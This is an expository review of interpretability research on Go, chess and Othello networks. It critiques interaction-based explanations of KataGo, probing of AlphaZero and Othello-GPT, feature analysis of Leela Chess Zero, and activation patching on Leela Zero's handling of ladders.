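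The method can also adjust the score of each board by up to 0.38 to absorb noise. Noise is a problem here because an interaction among ten stones combines all 1,024 scores. If the errors in those scores are independent and equally large, the error in the interaction is about 32 times as large as in a single score. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026), which applies the same method to language models, also warns that a little noise can strongly affect interactions among many inputs. But 0.38 is a generous allowance, enough to turn an even game into a 59 per cent chance for White.

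In the first version of the experiment, 80 to 85 per cent of the interactions had negligible effects. But most of those with large effects involved many stones, and Zhou and colleagues regard such interactions as the network's memory of one particular board rather than a shape that recurs across games. In their example, three interactions of three stones each carry over from one position to another, but an interaction of eight stones does not.

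They trace the problem to unbalanced boards. Players alternate, so real games have similar numbers of black and white stones, but removing stones at random can leave White several stones ahead. The network's score levels off as that lead grows. Suppose one extra white stone is worth 1, two are worth 2, and a third adds nothing. The AND interaction of the three stones is then 2 − 6 + 3 = −1, even if they are in different corners and unrelated.

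Zhou and colleagues therefore subtract from each score a correction that depends only on how many more white stones than black ones remain. They start with the average score of boards with the same difference, then adjust it, again to minimise the total size of the interactions. They can also give interactions among six or more stones more weight in that total to discourage them further.

With the correction, over 90 per cent of the interactions in 50 game positions were small, and interactions among many stones became much weaker. The weakening is the less impressive result, because the method adjusted the correction to make the interactions as small as possible. A single position still needed about 100 to 250 interactions.

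This is a lot for a player to learn. In *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations*, Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken (2024) criticize nSHAP for a similar reason. nSHAP also scores every subset of the inputs, so its explanations grow exponentially with the number of inputs and are hard to interpret. The paper proposes dividing the inputs into a few parts that interact significantly, using a statistical test that also helps detect spurious interactions.

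Zhou and colleagues instead looked for coalitions, which are combinations of stones that appear together in many interactions. For example, the sets {1, 3, 8}, {1, 3, 8, 9} and {1, 3, 4, 5, 8} all contain the coalition {1, 3, 8}. They used a formula from Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2023), *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, to calculate how much a coalition $T$ contributes to White's score:

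$$\varphi(T) = \sum_{S\supseteq T} \frac{|T|}{|S|}\,\big[I_{\text{and}}(S) + I_{\text{or}}(S)\big]$$

Each interaction that contains the whole coalition contributes a share of its effect to the coalition. If three stones have an interaction of 0.6, a pair among them gets two thirds of it, or 0.4. Interactions that contain only some of the coalition's stones contribute nothing.

### What the professionals recognised

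Zhou and colleagues marked 50 coalitions by hand, with guidance from professional players. They then asked professionals to interpret a selection, and show 16 coalitions from four games. They report "many" cases that fit human understanding and "a few" that conflict with it, but don't count either. The players also co-wrote the paper, according to a footnote, so they were not independent judges.

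In game 1, adding white stone 1 to a coalition of stones 2, 3 and 8, or to one of stones 2, 3 and 7, lowered White's attribution. The players agreed that stone 1 was a low-value move. In game 2, the coalition of stones 1, 5 and 8 had a higher attribution than stones 1, 2 and 8. This made sense to the players because white stone 5 protects four other white stones, while stone 2 does much less. In game 3, stones 1, 3 and 8 had a higher attribution without stone 2 than with it, and the players said that stone 2 wastes a move once the others are in place.

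Other results in the same games confused the players. In game 3, stones 6, 7 and 8 together had an attribution of +1.00, which favours White, but stones 3, 6 and 7 had −1.15, which favours Black. In game 4, stones 1, 2, 3 and 4 had an attribution of +1.34, but replacing stone 4 with stone 9 gave −1.71. In another game, shown in the appendix, the attributions implied that a black stone was a low-value move, but the players considered it valuable.

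Zhou and colleagues present the conflicts as possible new insights into Go, but the attribution formula can produce confusing results even when the network is doing something ordinary.

In the two-stone example, stone 1 alone has an attribution of 0.65, which is 0.4 plus half of the pair's 0.5. The pair's attribution is only 0.5, because the formula leaves out what each stone does alone. By the reasoning Zhou and colleagues apply to games 1 and 3, stone 2 is a low-value move because adding it lowers the attribution from 0.65 to 0.5. Yet adding it raises the network's score from 0.4 to 1.2. The players may still be right about games 1 and 3, but a fall in attribution is poor evidence that the network also gives those moves a low value. Comparing the network's scores with and without the stone would test this directly, and the method already computes those scores.

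The sign of an attribution is also unreliable. For the same four scores, the OR account gives the pair an attribution of −0.5 instead of +0.5. Single stones don't have this problem, since stone 1 gets 0.65 in both accounts.

Suppose that a white group lives if at least two of three stones are on the board, and that the score is 1 if it lives and 0 if it dies. The AND account gives +1 to each pair and −2 to all three together. The attribution of the coalition of stones 1 and 2 is then 1 − 4/3, or about −0.33, so it appears to favour Black even though these two stones save White's group. A professional would be right to find this baffling and could learn nothing about Go from it.

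Another exact account of this example assigns +1 to each stone, −1 if any of the three is present, and −1 if all three are. The pair's attribution is now −1.33. Both accounts have a total weight of 5, and no exact account built from AND and OR interactions has a smaller one, so we can't choose between them by preferring the smaller weight. Neither account contains the description a player would give, "any two of the three will do".

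The formula extends the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that splits the effect of each interaction equally among its members. *Explainability is NOT a Game* argues that the Shapley value can assign more importance to inputs that are irrelevant to a prediction than to relevant ones. *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, a 2026 conference talk, covers both the flaws and a proposed correction. These objections apply more to the attributions than to the underlying interactions.

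### What a small number of interactions can show

Harsanyi's numbers can reproduce any list of 1,024 scores exactly, whether the scores come from KataGo, an untrained network or a random number generator. *Values of Games for Information Decomposition* (2022) explains that these numbers are coordinates in a fixed system. Every list of 1,024 scores has such coordinates, just as every point on a map has a latitude and a longitude.

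The evidence must therefore come from sparsity, meaning that only a few interactions are large. But some sparsity is also guaranteed. Once the score with all ten stones removed is fixed, the method has 2,046 interactions to match 1,023 scores. By a standard result in linear programming, some solution with the smallest total weight uses at most 1,023 interactions. So even for random scores, half of the interactions could be exactly zero, and the noise allowance and the correction for unbalanced boards would allow further reductions.

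The figure of over 90 per cent is well above half, which suggests that the network's scores have structure. It is hard to say how much, because Zhou and colleagues report no results for random scores or for an untrained network. They also count an interaction as large only if it exceeds 15 per cent of the largest one, so a single very large interaction can make many others fall below the threshold.

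Sparsity also doesn't require any knowledge of Go. If a network only subtracted the number of black stones from the number of white ones, an explanation with ten interactions, one for each stone, would be correct, but players would learn nothing from it.

Zhou and colleagues checked how well the extracted interactions reproduce KataGo's scores. They sorted all 1,024 boards by score and plotted the error averaged over 50 neighbouring boards. This averaging can hide large errors on individual boards. Their formula for the reproduced score also adds up all the interactions rather than only the large ones, so a close match is nearly automatic.

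The same group later ran a better test on other kinds of networks. In *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) studied models that recognise images, generate text and classify three-dimensional shapes. They kept only the 100 largest interactions for each input, out of about 2,000 in most cases, and these explained 99.7 per cent of the variation in the scores. The average number of large interactions ranged from about 10 to 79, depending on the model. *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (2026) likewise found about 50 per input. These counts are not directly comparable with the 100 to 250 for Go, since the definition of "large" varies and Zhang and colleagues did not test a Go network.

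The group also has a mathematical proof of sparsity, but its conditions fit Go poorly. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* assumes, among other things, that a network becomes more confident as less of its input is hidden. This is reasonable for a photograph of a dog. In Go, restoring a white stone usually raises White's score and restoring a black one usually lowers it, so there is no reason to expect the score to rise steadily as stones return. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to check whether KataGo's network meets the conditions, so they measured sparsity by experiment.

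Even very sparse interactions would describe only the network's outputs. Zhang and colleagues treat an explanation as faithful if it concisely matches the outputs on masked inputs (inputs with parts hidden). This does not establish faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, because two networks that compute the same 1,024 scores in different ways get exactly the same interactions.

The group has conceded parts of this. In *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023), Li and Zhang wrote that existing studies had not sufficiently supported the claim that networks learn symbolic concepts, and they proposed four requirements for testing it. *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* (2023) says that no theory ensures that interactions match concepts in human cognition. Zhang and colleagues now add that AND and OR interactions are "not the only possible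 representation" of what a network computes. They defend these interactions as a concise and intuitive way to view the computation, and point to evidence that the same interactions recur across inputs and models. The Go paper makes a stronger claim, calling the interactions the primitive logic that the network uses to play.

### Boards that no game would produce

The method needs the network's score on all 1,024 boards, and most of them are strange. Removing a stone changes the position as well as hiding information, because the empty point may give one group a new liberty and leave a hole in the wall around another. If all five black stones are removed and the white ones stay, White gains five free moves. Zhou and colleagues note that changing one or two stones can reverse the result of a game.

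A network's scores may be unreliable on positions unlike those in its training. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) describes a problem containing *ishinoshita*, a rare pattern in which a player lets the opponent capture some stones and then captures stones in return. An AlphaZero-style network misjudged positions in the problem, and the paper suggests such patterns were too rare in its training data. Boards with random gaps are probably even rarer.

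Boards with deleted stones also lack a history. The network that Ling and colleagues studied receives the seven previous positions and the current one, but no sequence of moves leads to a board that has just had six stones deleted. By contrast, *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026), which uses KataGo to build test positions for Go-playing language models, keeps the complete legal history of every position.

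Changing what counts as "absent" can change the explanation of the same network. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) shows this with a function that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. If the comparison point sets both inputs to 0, a common attribution method gives each input half of the credit. If it sets only the second input to 0, the second gets all the credit. Both results are valid because they measure the change from different comparison points.

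*Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024) reports that the group has developed a way to learn the best value for representing a missing input. That may help with images, where a patch can have many neutral colours. But a point on a Go board can only be black, white or empty, and an empty point is already a meaningful part of the position. It might be more natural to compare the position with one where the stone is elsewhere, as if the player had chosen another move. This would keep the number of stones of each colour the same, though the result would depend on where the stone went.

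The correction for unbalanced boards adds a separate problem. The interactions now add up to the network's score minus the correction, so a reader has to add the correction back to recover what KataGo computed. The correction also removes a real feature of the network's judgement, the levelling-off in which a side that is already winning gains little from another stone. A faithful account of the network would have to mention this.

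KataGo also estimates how many points a player will win by. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* uses this score lead to compare moves, because winning chances can level off in unbalanced positions. Applying the method to the score lead might make most of the correction unnecessary.

### New knowledge or an artefact?

A surprising attribution, such as the +1.00 for stones 6, 7 and 8, may be an artifact of the method, with no corresponding evaluation in the network. If the network does value the shape, that evaluation may be wrong, or it may be correct and players could learn from it.

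The easiest way to look for an artefact is to repeat the calculation with different settings. Researchers could halve the noise allowance, leave out the correction, or choose a different set of ten stones that still includes stones 6, 7 and 8. If the attribution changes sign, it is an artefact and doesn't need to be explained to a professional. Researchers could also compare the network's plain scores with and without the three stones, which would reveal cases like the group that needs any two of three.

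If the result holds up, they could look for the shape in other positions, because a set of numbered stones on one board is not yet a shape that a player can recognise elsewhere. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* found a similar weakness in language models, which often explained Go moves with facts about fixed points, such as three black stones on a particular stretch of the board. The paper's own method looks for properties that are more common in winning positions than in losing ones. It raised the best model's average score on new positions from 0.159 to 0.314, where 1 would be perfect. That is still low, so finding properties that apply to new positions is hard even with a method designed for it.

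The positions should come from legal games. Researchers could collect positions that contain the proposed shape, pair each with a similar position that lacks it, and predict which of the two the network will rate higher. They would then not need to delete any stones.

A second network would help show whether a judgement is peculiar to KataGo. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) compared KataGo's estimates of who controls each point with those of Leela Zero, another open-source Go program. To compare interactions, Zhang and colleagues trained two image networks of the same design on separate halves of a dataset and looked for interactions that both had learned. The networks shared more than 70 per cent of the effect of single inputs, but only about a third of the effect of interactions among six inputs. Positive effects were also shared more often than negative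 ones (42.7 against 31.6 per cent). If Go networks behave like these image networks, many of the larger interactions behind a coalition's attribution would not reappear in a second network.

*Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) searches from the start for interactions that several networks share, and reports that they are also sparser than plain AND interactions. This would be a better reason than small weight alone to prefer one exact account to another. Two networks could still share a mistake, particularly if both learned from self-play.

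Finding out whether the network is right requires playing games from the paired positions. KataGo could play many of them with a long search, much as Pálsson and Björnsson replayed Breakthrough games with a piece removed. If the side with the unfamiliar shape wins more often, and still does when other programs play both sides, professionals would have a good reason to study the shape. Zhou and colleagues report no such games for any of the coalitions that confused their players.

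## Human concepts found inside chess and Othello networks

Zhou and colleagues' interactions describe a network's outputs. Researchers can also search the network's activations for something like king safety in chess or an eye in Go. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, a 2021 DeepMind preprint, gives a practical reason to do so. If strong networks represent the game in ways that don't resemble human concepts, people will have trouble understanding even a faithful explanation of their decisions.

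### How a probe works

Researchers usually look for a concept with a probe, a small model trained to predict one chosen fact from a network's activations. If the fact is whether the player to move is in check, they label many positions using an ordinary chess program, run the network on them and record the activations of one layer. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Training adjusts these weights to make the total predict the answer, and leaves the network unchanged. The researchers then score the probe on new positions.

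When the fact is a number, such as a difference in pawns, the score is usually

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (c_i - g_i)^2}{\sum_i (c_i - \bar{c})^2}$$

where $c_i$ is the true value for position $i$, $g_i$ is the probe's prediction and $\bar{c}$ is the average true value. A probe that always predicts the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

A high probe score alone is weak evidence that a network has learned a concept, because the input already contains every fact about the position. For example, if the input has 64 numbers for white queens, one per square, their sum shows whether White has a queen, so a probe on the raw board would score perfectly. A probe may also do well on a network with random weights, which passes on much of its input in scrambled form. Researchers therefore train the same kind of probe on the raw input and on a randomly initialised network, and attribute only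 the improvement over both to learning.

A network can make information about the position easier to read, though it can't add any. Recognising check means following lines from the enemy pieces to the king and seeing what stands in between, which a weighted sum of the raw board can't do in general. If a weighted sum of a later layer's activations can recognise check, the earlier layers have already done most of the computation.

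The argument for simple probes is that a large probe might compute the concept itself, leading researchers to wrongly attribute it to the network. But a simple probe might miss a concept that the network stores in a more complicated form. In *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, Pálsson and Björnsson describe the choice between simple and large probes as still under debate.

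### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess entirely from self-play, so any human concepts in its network did not come from human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, the published version of the DeepMind study, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) probed the network for 116 concepts of their own and for the components of Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation. They trained a separate probe for each concept at each of the network's 20 layers, and repeated this for many versions of the network saved over a million training steps. For continuous concepts, such as Stockfish's scores, they trained each probe on 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on another 30,000. Their controls included the raw input, the untrained network and a set of random answers. The probes scored zero everywhere on the random answers.

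Many concepts were hard to read from the network until about 32,000 training steps. After that, probe scores rose steeply through the early layers and levelled off at around the tenth. The preprint reports an $r^2$ above 0.75 for Stockfish's total score. The probe for whether the opponent threatens mate in one kept improving through the later layers.

Other concepts were never easy to read from the network's activations, and most of these, according to the preprint, concern pawns. A few became easier to read and then harder. As AlphaZero got stronger, its activations matched Stockfish's score for threats more closely at first, and later less closely. Stockfish's material score became harder to read from the later layers after 100,000 training steps. Such a decline could mean that the network dropped information it no longer needed, or that it developed a better notion of a threat than Stockfish's.

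The probes' largest errors show how a network's evaluation can differ from a label for a good reason. In 12 positions, the probe's estimate of Stockfish's total score was far too favourable to White, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen as part of an exchange. Stockfish's formula can ignore such captures because Stockfish searches through exchanges before applying it. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so McGrath and colleagues suspect that its network has to encode some look-ahead. The probe's estimate may therefore have been a more accurate evaluation of the position than the Stockfish score it failed to predict.

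McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict the network's value output from human concepts alone. They fitted a weight for each type of piece using only the differences in piece counts, and after 128,000 training steps the weights were close to the piece values that beginners learn. When they used Stockfish's broader concepts, material and space became important first, from about 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility became important much later, mostly from 32,000 steps. The weight for imbalance, which is Stockfish's bonus for particular combinations of pieces, soon returned to almost zero. Probes could still detect imbalance in early layers but not in the last one, which is consistent with the value output not using it.

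Former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author of the study, compared games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. The version at 16,000 steps lost all 100 games to the version at 32,000, and he attributed this to its crude understanding of material. In the later pairings, he thought the stronger version's main advantage was a better understanding of king safety. His account agrees with the order of learning suggested by the fitted weights. Because he had not yet seen the study's other results, this agreement is stronger evidence than a player's comment on a finished explanation would be.

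Human concepts still leave a lot of AlphaZero's play unexplained. McGrath and colleagues trained it four times and looked at one position in the Ruy Lopez, a standard opening, where experts consider two replies about equally good. Two of the networks gave one reply a probability of about 90 per cent, and the other two gave the other reply more than 85 per cent. They also broke the activations of later layers into recurring patterns without using human labels, and most of these patterns remained unexplained.

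### Go terms from players' comments

Chess researchers can borrow definitions from Stockfish, but nobody has written a good rule for many Go terms. Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, used players' comments instead. They collected 9,524 full-board games with 458,182 comments from the Go Teaching Ladder, where volunteers reviewed the games of weaker players. They used linear probes to predict whether the comment on each position contained a given term, such as "atari" (a threat to capture on the next move).

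They probed two policy networks. One had learned to imitate human games, and the other came from ELF OpenGo, whose value network Ling and colleagues explained with saliency maps. The scores are areas under the curve, as in the SARFA study, so 0.5 is chance.

| Term | Meaning | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | attack on a stone approaching a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Fuseki | the opening | 0.85 | 0.84 |
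| Ko | repeated capture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Atari | threat to capture | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Eye | surrounded empty space | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Up | towards the centre | 0.56 | 0.58 |

The terms were easier to predict than 60 ordinary control words, and easier to predict from the imitation network than from a randomly initialised network of the same design. Tomlin and colleagues also wrote rules to detect cuts, eyes, ladders and walls on the board. Probes detected these patterns almost perfectly, with average scores of 0.96 and 0.98, and did best in early layers. Probes for the words in the comments averaged only 0.68 and 0.70, and did best in later layers. Tomlin and colleagues take this as a sign that later layers hold abstractions similar to those players use.

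The network may represent eyes well despite the mediocre score for "eye". The probe has to predict when a teacher would mention eyes, which depends on the pupil as well as the board. Reviewers often leave out an eye because everyone can see it, and they mention things that never happened in the game. High scores can also mislead. Reviewers are more likely to discuss the opening when the board is nearly empty, so the number of stones alone would probably predict "fuseki" quite well. The control word "opponents" reached 0.85 and 0.89, and Tomlin and colleagues think this is because it correlates with Go concepts.

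The two networks' scores also correlated at 0.97, although the networks had different designs and training. Both networks may have learned the same concepts, or some words may be easier to guess from a Go position, whichever network processes it.

### Why a network may not use a concept that a probe can read

A network may contain a concept without using it. Suppose a chess network tracks every pawn because pawns matter in many ways. A probe could then recover how many pawns stand on dark squares, even if that number never affects the network's evaluation. The probe's weights add up the pawns, so the network need not compute the total. McGrath and colleagues therefore call their results correlations, and Tomlin and colleagues make no causal claim either.

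In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) compared Stockfish's older, hand-written evaluation with the small neural network that replaces it in newer versions. The older evaluation needs no probe because it is a sum of named parts, such as mobility and king safety. The study found that the two evaluations differ in places. For example, the network can detect certain threats without searching, and it judges king safety differently.

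To measure a concept's importance, Pálsson and Björnsson removed every position containing it from the training data and trained a new network on the rest. If the new network played much worse, the concept was important. They tested concepts that players consider important, such as having two bishops against an opponent without the pair, and less important ones, such as a pair of knights. They also invented a concept they expected to be useless, exactly five pawns on dark squares. They compared each concept's importance with the probe results.

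They conclude that a linear probe's accuracy on a concept is a somewhat unreliable guide to that concept's importance. Pálsson's dissertation describes the correlation between the two as only moderate. Ranking concepts by probe accuracy would therefore get the order partly right, but any one concept could be out of place.

Pálsson and Björnsson's measure of importance isn't perfect either. A network that has never seen a position where only one side has a queen has no experience of a whole class of positions, so it might play them badly for reasons other than the missing concept. They knew they might do more damage than they intended, and they checked how the retrained networks valued the different pieces.

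They recommend using more complex probes and, as an additional control, probing the retrained network for the concept missing from its training data. If the probe still detects the concept well, its success on the normal network can't show that the network learned the concept from positions that contain it.

Researchers can also edit the activations to remove or change the information that the probe reads, then check whether the network's output changes accordingly. This method can fail too. Pálsson and Björnsson cite studies of other networks in which removing a concept also destroyed useful information, or in which later layers recovered what researchers had removed. The method has worked most clearly on a network that plays Othello.

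### Othello-GPT and the colour of a disc

Othello uses an 8×8 board and discs that are black on one side and white on the other. A player must place a disc so that a straight line of the opponent's discs lies between it and another of the player's discs. The player then flips the opponent's discs in that line.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained Othello-GPT for their 2022 paper *Emergent World Representations*. It is a small language model that predicts the next move from a list of earlier moves, such as "D3, C5", without being given the board or the rules. Most of the experiments used a version trained on 20 million random legal games, so it learned which moves are legal rather than which are good. After training, only about one in 10,000 of its top predictions was illegal.

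Li and colleagues tested whether the network kept track of the board or had merely memorised which moves tend to follow which. They trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes misread about a fifth of the squares, which was not much better than their result on an untrained network. Probes with an extra layer, which can compute more than a weighted sum, misread under 2 per cent.

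The network seemed to store the board in a complicated form. To test whether the network used this stored board, Li and colleagues picked a disc and altered the activations until the probe read the opposite colour. The network's predicted moves then changed to fit the edited board. Compared with the legal moves on the edited board, its predictions had on average about 2.7 errors per position without the edit and about 0.1 with it. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game could reach.

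In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found a simpler description. They trained linear probes to label each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. These probes were right about 99 per cent of the time. The network had stored the board in a simple form, which earlier linear probes had missed because they were trained on the wrong labels.

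Those probes failed because a disc's colour is the product of two values, and a linear probe can only add multiples of them. Let $m$ be $+1$ if a disc belongs to the player to move and $-1$ if it belongs to the opponent. Let $t$ be $+1$ if Black is to move and $-1$ if White is. The colour is then $m \times t$, with $+1$ for black and $-1$ for white. No sum of multiples of $m$ and $t$ equals this product in all four cases. A probe with an extra layer can compute the product, which is why the more complex probes succeeded.

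Nanda and colleagues also edited the network's representation of the board by shifting its activations along the direction that distinguishes "mine" from "yours". This simple addition changed the predicted moves about as well as Li and colleagues' more elaborate edits. *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar, 2026) tests similar edits on a network trained on chess moves.

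Describing discs as "mine" and "yours" suits the Othello network's task because the rule for a legal move is then the same for both players. With "black" and "white", the network would need a separate set of rules for each player. People describe the board by colour because those labels, unlike "mine" and "yours", don't swap every turn. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between the two descriptions.

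So a probe can fail because the researcher described the concept in the wrong terms. In Othello the right terms were easy to find, because there were only two sensible ways to describe a disc. McGrath and colleagues had avoided the problem in chess by defining many of their concepts for "the playing side". If a Go network represented influence or good shape differently from the way players think of them, the difference would be much harder to notice, because nobody knows what the alternative descriptions would be.

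Even in Othello, the network matches human understanding of the board better than human understanding of the rules. A player can state the rule for a legal move in one sentence that applies to every line on the board. *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics* (jylin04, JackS, Karvonen and Rager, 2024) argues that the network has no such general rule. Many of its neurons instead follow separate local rules, each covering a few squares. One rule might make a particular edge square legal when the next square along the row is "yours" and the one after it is "mine". Another rule would cover the same pattern elsewhere. The rules overlap, and together they nearly always identify the legal moves correctly.

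In Othello, a move is legal if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, and the network does represent those discs as the opponent's. But it would be wrong to explain the network's predictions by saying that it applies the rule about trapped lines, even though that explanation predicts nearly every output correctly.

### Features that researchers name afterwards

A probe can only find concepts that researchers thought to look for. Researchers can also split the network's activity into recurring parts and then try to name them. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does this with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's training method. The version it studies plays at grandmaster level without search.

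Individual neurons are hard to label because each may respond to several unrelated things. Lin and colleagues therefore trained simpler modules to imitate each layer of the network. Transcoders imitate the processing within each square, and Lorsa modules imitate attention, which carries information between squares. Each module has 16,384 features, and only 30 can be active on a square at once, which makes it more likely that each feature stands for something specific.

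Three chess players, rated from above 1000 to above 2100, scored how consistent each feature's activations looked on a scale of 1 to 5. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, Lorsa features 3.73 and the network's own neurons 2.05. The players also rated the features as more complex than the neurons, so the higher consistency did not come from choosing simpler patterns. However, the scores measure only plausibility, meaning whether people could see a pattern.

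Lin and colleagues then tested some of the feature labels with written rules. Precision is how often a feature's label is true when the feature is active. Recall is how often the feature is active when the label is true. The labels below describe the board from the point of view of the player to move.

| Label | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent's knight | 100% | 100% |
| Square the predicted move goes to | 99.2% | 78.7% |
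| Squares an opposing rook covers along its row | 99.3% | 23.8% |
| Squares of the same colour as the king's | 100% | 8.6% |
| Checkmate threats by the opposing queen | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| Square the predicted move starts from | 88.0% | 1.7% |

The last label is nearly always true when the feature is active, but the feature is inactive in about 59 of every 60 cases the label covers. Someone who knew only the label could not predict when the feature would be active. The feature must also depend on some condition that the label leaves out.

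Suppose a feature responds only to knights that can capture a rook. If the network nearly always makes the capture, the label "square the predicted move starts from" will have high precision and very low recall, but it will leave out the knight and the rook. Lin and colleagues suggest that the network often makes finer distinctions than their labels do, so that several features each cover part of one human concept. Part of the low recall may also come from their threshold, since they count a feature as active only above 10 per cent of its maximum.

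If several features share the concept, together they should cover most of its cases. If the label is too broad, adding the missing condition should raise recall without lowering precision. A separate problem is that the checkmate-threat feature has low precision, with a third of its activations occurring where the label is false.

### A checkmate the network rates second

Lin and colleagues used the features to study a position where White can checkmate by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen. The network gave this move 28.8 per cent and gave 35.8 per cent to a pawn capture that only gives check. Such failures are rare, as the network was right on 99.6 per cent of 20,000 mate-in-one puzzles.

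The checkmate works because a white bishop on d3 protects the queen on h7 and a black knight blocks Black's rook from defending that square. Lin and colleagues found features that seem to represent both facts. When they cut the link that carries the bishop's influence from d3 to h7 in three Lorsa features, the checkmate's probability fell from 28.8 to 23.4 per cent. When they copied the rook-coverage feature onto h7, as if the rook defended the pawn there, the probability fell to 9.3 per cent. Both drops are what a chess player would expect, so they support this interpretation of the features better than the labels alone do.

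White's pawn on g2 lowers the probability the network gives to the checkmate, although the pawn has no obvious part in it. Removing the pawn from the board raises the probability to 91.7 per cent, and switching off the feature that detects the pawn raises it to 90.6 per cent. Lin and colleagues explain that the pawn protects White's queen on h3. Without the pawn feature, the network treats the queen as unprotected and favours moving it. They add that the network detects a possible rook attack along the g-file in a different place, which makes the competing pawn capture less attractive.

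The explanation is plausible, but their experiments support only a small part of it. Switching off the pawn feature raised the checkmate's probability by about 62 percentage points. Directly suppressing the feature they link to the queen's protection, at twice the strength needed to switch it off, raised it by only 3.6 points. Copying the rook-attack feature to its new place lowered the probability of the competing pawn capture by 3.2 points, while switching off the pawn feature lowered it by almost 35. Unless the two effects are stronger in combination, most of the pawn feature's influence runs through parts of the network that the explanation doesn't mention.

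## How Leela Zero judges ladders

A ladder is a Go tactic whose result can depend on one distant stone. A beginner can check that result by placing stones on a board, whereas deciding how White's pawn on g2 should affect a chess network's output takes some chess judgement. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (Du, 2023) uses ladders to study Leela Zero, a Go program that closely copies AlphaGo Zero, and traces how the distant stone changes the network's output.

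### The staircase and the stone in its way

Suppose a single white stone has black stones to its left, above it and below it, and there is another black stone just below the empty point on its right. That empty point is White's only liberty, so White extends there. The chain of two stones now has two liberties, one further right and one above the new stone. Black takes the one on the right. White extends upwards and again has two liberties, and Black takes the upper one. White has to extend to the right again, which repeats the earlier position one line higher and one line further right.

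Each diagonal step takes four moves, two from each side. White's chain grows in a staircase pattern until it reaches the edge of the board. There, an extension gives it one liberty instead of two, so Black captures the whole chain.

In the simplest case, a ladder breaker is a white stone in the staircase's path. When White's chain reaches it, White gains extra liberties and Black's next move no longer threatens to capture. Black's stones along the staircase then have many weaknesses, and White can often attack two of them at once. So Black should usually start a ladder only if there is no ladder breaker.

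Go players call working out a ladder in their heads "reading". A beginner's lesson from the Go server Pandanet includes a ladder that fails because one distant stone has moved. Reading a ladder can mean looking about 60 moves ahead, according to xela's *How LZ reads out ladders*, but nearly all of them are forced, so there is only one line to follow.

Strong players don't need to read out a whole ladder. In the forum thread *What's it like reading out a ladder?* (2016), macelee, a five-dan player, recommends reading a few moves and then picturing the two diagonal lines that will enclose the ladder. If a potential breaker is between the lines, or just touches them from outside, the ladder fails.

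This works for simple ladders. *Ladders Are PSPACE-Complete* (Crâşmaru and Tromp, 2001) covers the general case, and its result means that probably no method solves every ladder quickly as boards get larger. Du used only simple ladders, where the correct answer is clear.

### Ladders and convolutional networks

Ladders are a well-known weakness of Go networks. *A Dynamical Systems Approach for Static Evaluation in Go* (2011) argued that judging a long ladder from the position alone would be far harder than playing out the moves in a deep, narrow search. A policy network has to judge ladders without playing them out, because its input is only the current position and a few earlier ones.

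In *ELF OpenGo*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) tested their program on 100 ladder positions throughout its training. Its performance fluctuated a lot, and it still made mistakes late in training. Raising the search from 1,600 to 6,400 steps per move helped but did not eliminate the mistakes. An earlier version of the program had nevertheless won all 20 of its games against four top professionals. Tian and colleagues suspect that convolutional networks memorise particular ladder situations. Facebook AI (2019), in its announcement of the same work, suggests that the program learns ladders by brute force.

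Probes gave similar results. Tomlin and colleagues wrote rules for four board patterns, and ladders were by far the hardest of these to read from the activations. They were easier to read from ELF OpenGo than from the network that imitated human games, which often misplayed ladders.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) explains that KataGo uses a separate hand-written module to work out ladders and pass the results to the network as input. Explaining KataGo's ladder moves would therefore partly mean explaining that module. Leela Zero has no such module, so Du chose it even though KataGo is probably stronger.

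### Swapping activations between two boards

Du generated pairs of boards that contained the same ladder, one with a breaker and one without. Black was the attacker and had the next move. Du then recorded, without any tree search, the policy network's probability for the move that continues the ladder.

Over 50 pairs, the natural logarithm of this probability averaged −0.925 without a breaker (equivalent to a probability of 39.7 per cent) and −3.375 with one (3.4 per cent). The network therefore distinguishes the two cases as a player would. But Du used only two starting lengths, because the network judged shorter and longer ladders much less accurately. Du thinks long ladders were rare in the training games because players rarely play ladders out.

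Comparing outputs shows that the breaker matters but not where in the network, so Du used activation patching. The network processes the board with the breaker, and the researcher saves its activations. The network then processes the board without the breaker, but the researcher replaces the activations at a chosen place with the saved ones. If the ladder move's probability drops, that place carries information about the breaker that the rest of the network uses.

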